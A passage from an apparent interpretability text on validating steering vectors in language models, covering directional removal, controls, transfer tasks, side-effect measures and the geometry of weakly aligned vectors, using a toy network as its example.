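and checks whether the behaviour becomes rarer on prompts that normally produce it. Subtracting $\mu$ first matters because of anisotropy. If natural states have an average projection of 20 on $\hat v$ with a standard deviation of 2, setting the projection to zero would move a typical state ten standard deviations, and the model might fail for that reason alone. Setting it to the average avoids this.

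Removing a vector's direction from the activations can distinguish vectors that have the same effect when used for steering. In the toy network with a mean input of zero, removing the direction of $(1, 0, 1)$ or $(0, 0, 1)$ sets the output to zero for every input, while removing $(0, ½, 0)$ or $(-1, 0, 1)$ changes nothing. But removing $(½, ½, 0)$ also sets the output to zero, because the subtraction moves the dormant unit to $-x/2$. Removal can therefore create the same illusion as patching, so Makelov and colleagues' checks are useful here too.

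The behaviour may survive removal even if the model normally uses the direction, because later layers may recover the information from other tokens or from a second direction. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test, removing the direction at every token and every later layer. Removing a random direction is a poor control because it removes only about $1/d$ of the variance on average. A better control is to remove a direction for an unrelated behaviour, chosen so that hidden states vary about as much along it as they do along the tested direction.

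Testing vectors on a new task can distinguish ones that were equivalent on the original task, because a component that later layers ignore on one kind of prompt may matter on another. Suppose a second task in the toy network reads out the sum of the first and third units. Adding $(1, 0, 1)$ raises the output by 2, $(0, 0, 1)$ raises it by 1 and $(-1, 0, 1)$ has no effect, though all three had the same effect on the original task. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that their vectors remained equivalent on prompts with new topics and genres, but the same doubts about vector length and the strength of the original effect apply to that result.

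The best transfer tasks separate the concept from properties that are likely to accompany it. For the hypothetical politeness vector, one could limit every reply to one sentence of fixed length. If the vector still made replies more polite, length could not fully explain the effect. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent politeness differently in such short replies.

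Side effects help show whether a vector is specific. Researchers should compare them between vectors that change the target behaviour by the same amount, since matching the vectors by length would favour whichever steers less. Useful measures include accuracy on unrelated tasks and the change in next-token probabilities on neutral text. For example, truthfulness scores would not have revealed that the ungated truthfulness vector made Llama worse at mathematics.

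The geometry suggests why weakly aligned vectors are risky. If a vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the gradient of the target score, its component perpendicular to the gradient is 3.2 times as long as its component along the gradient. At a cosine of 0.1, it is about ten times as long. The perpendicular component does not affect the target score, but it may strongly affect other outputs.
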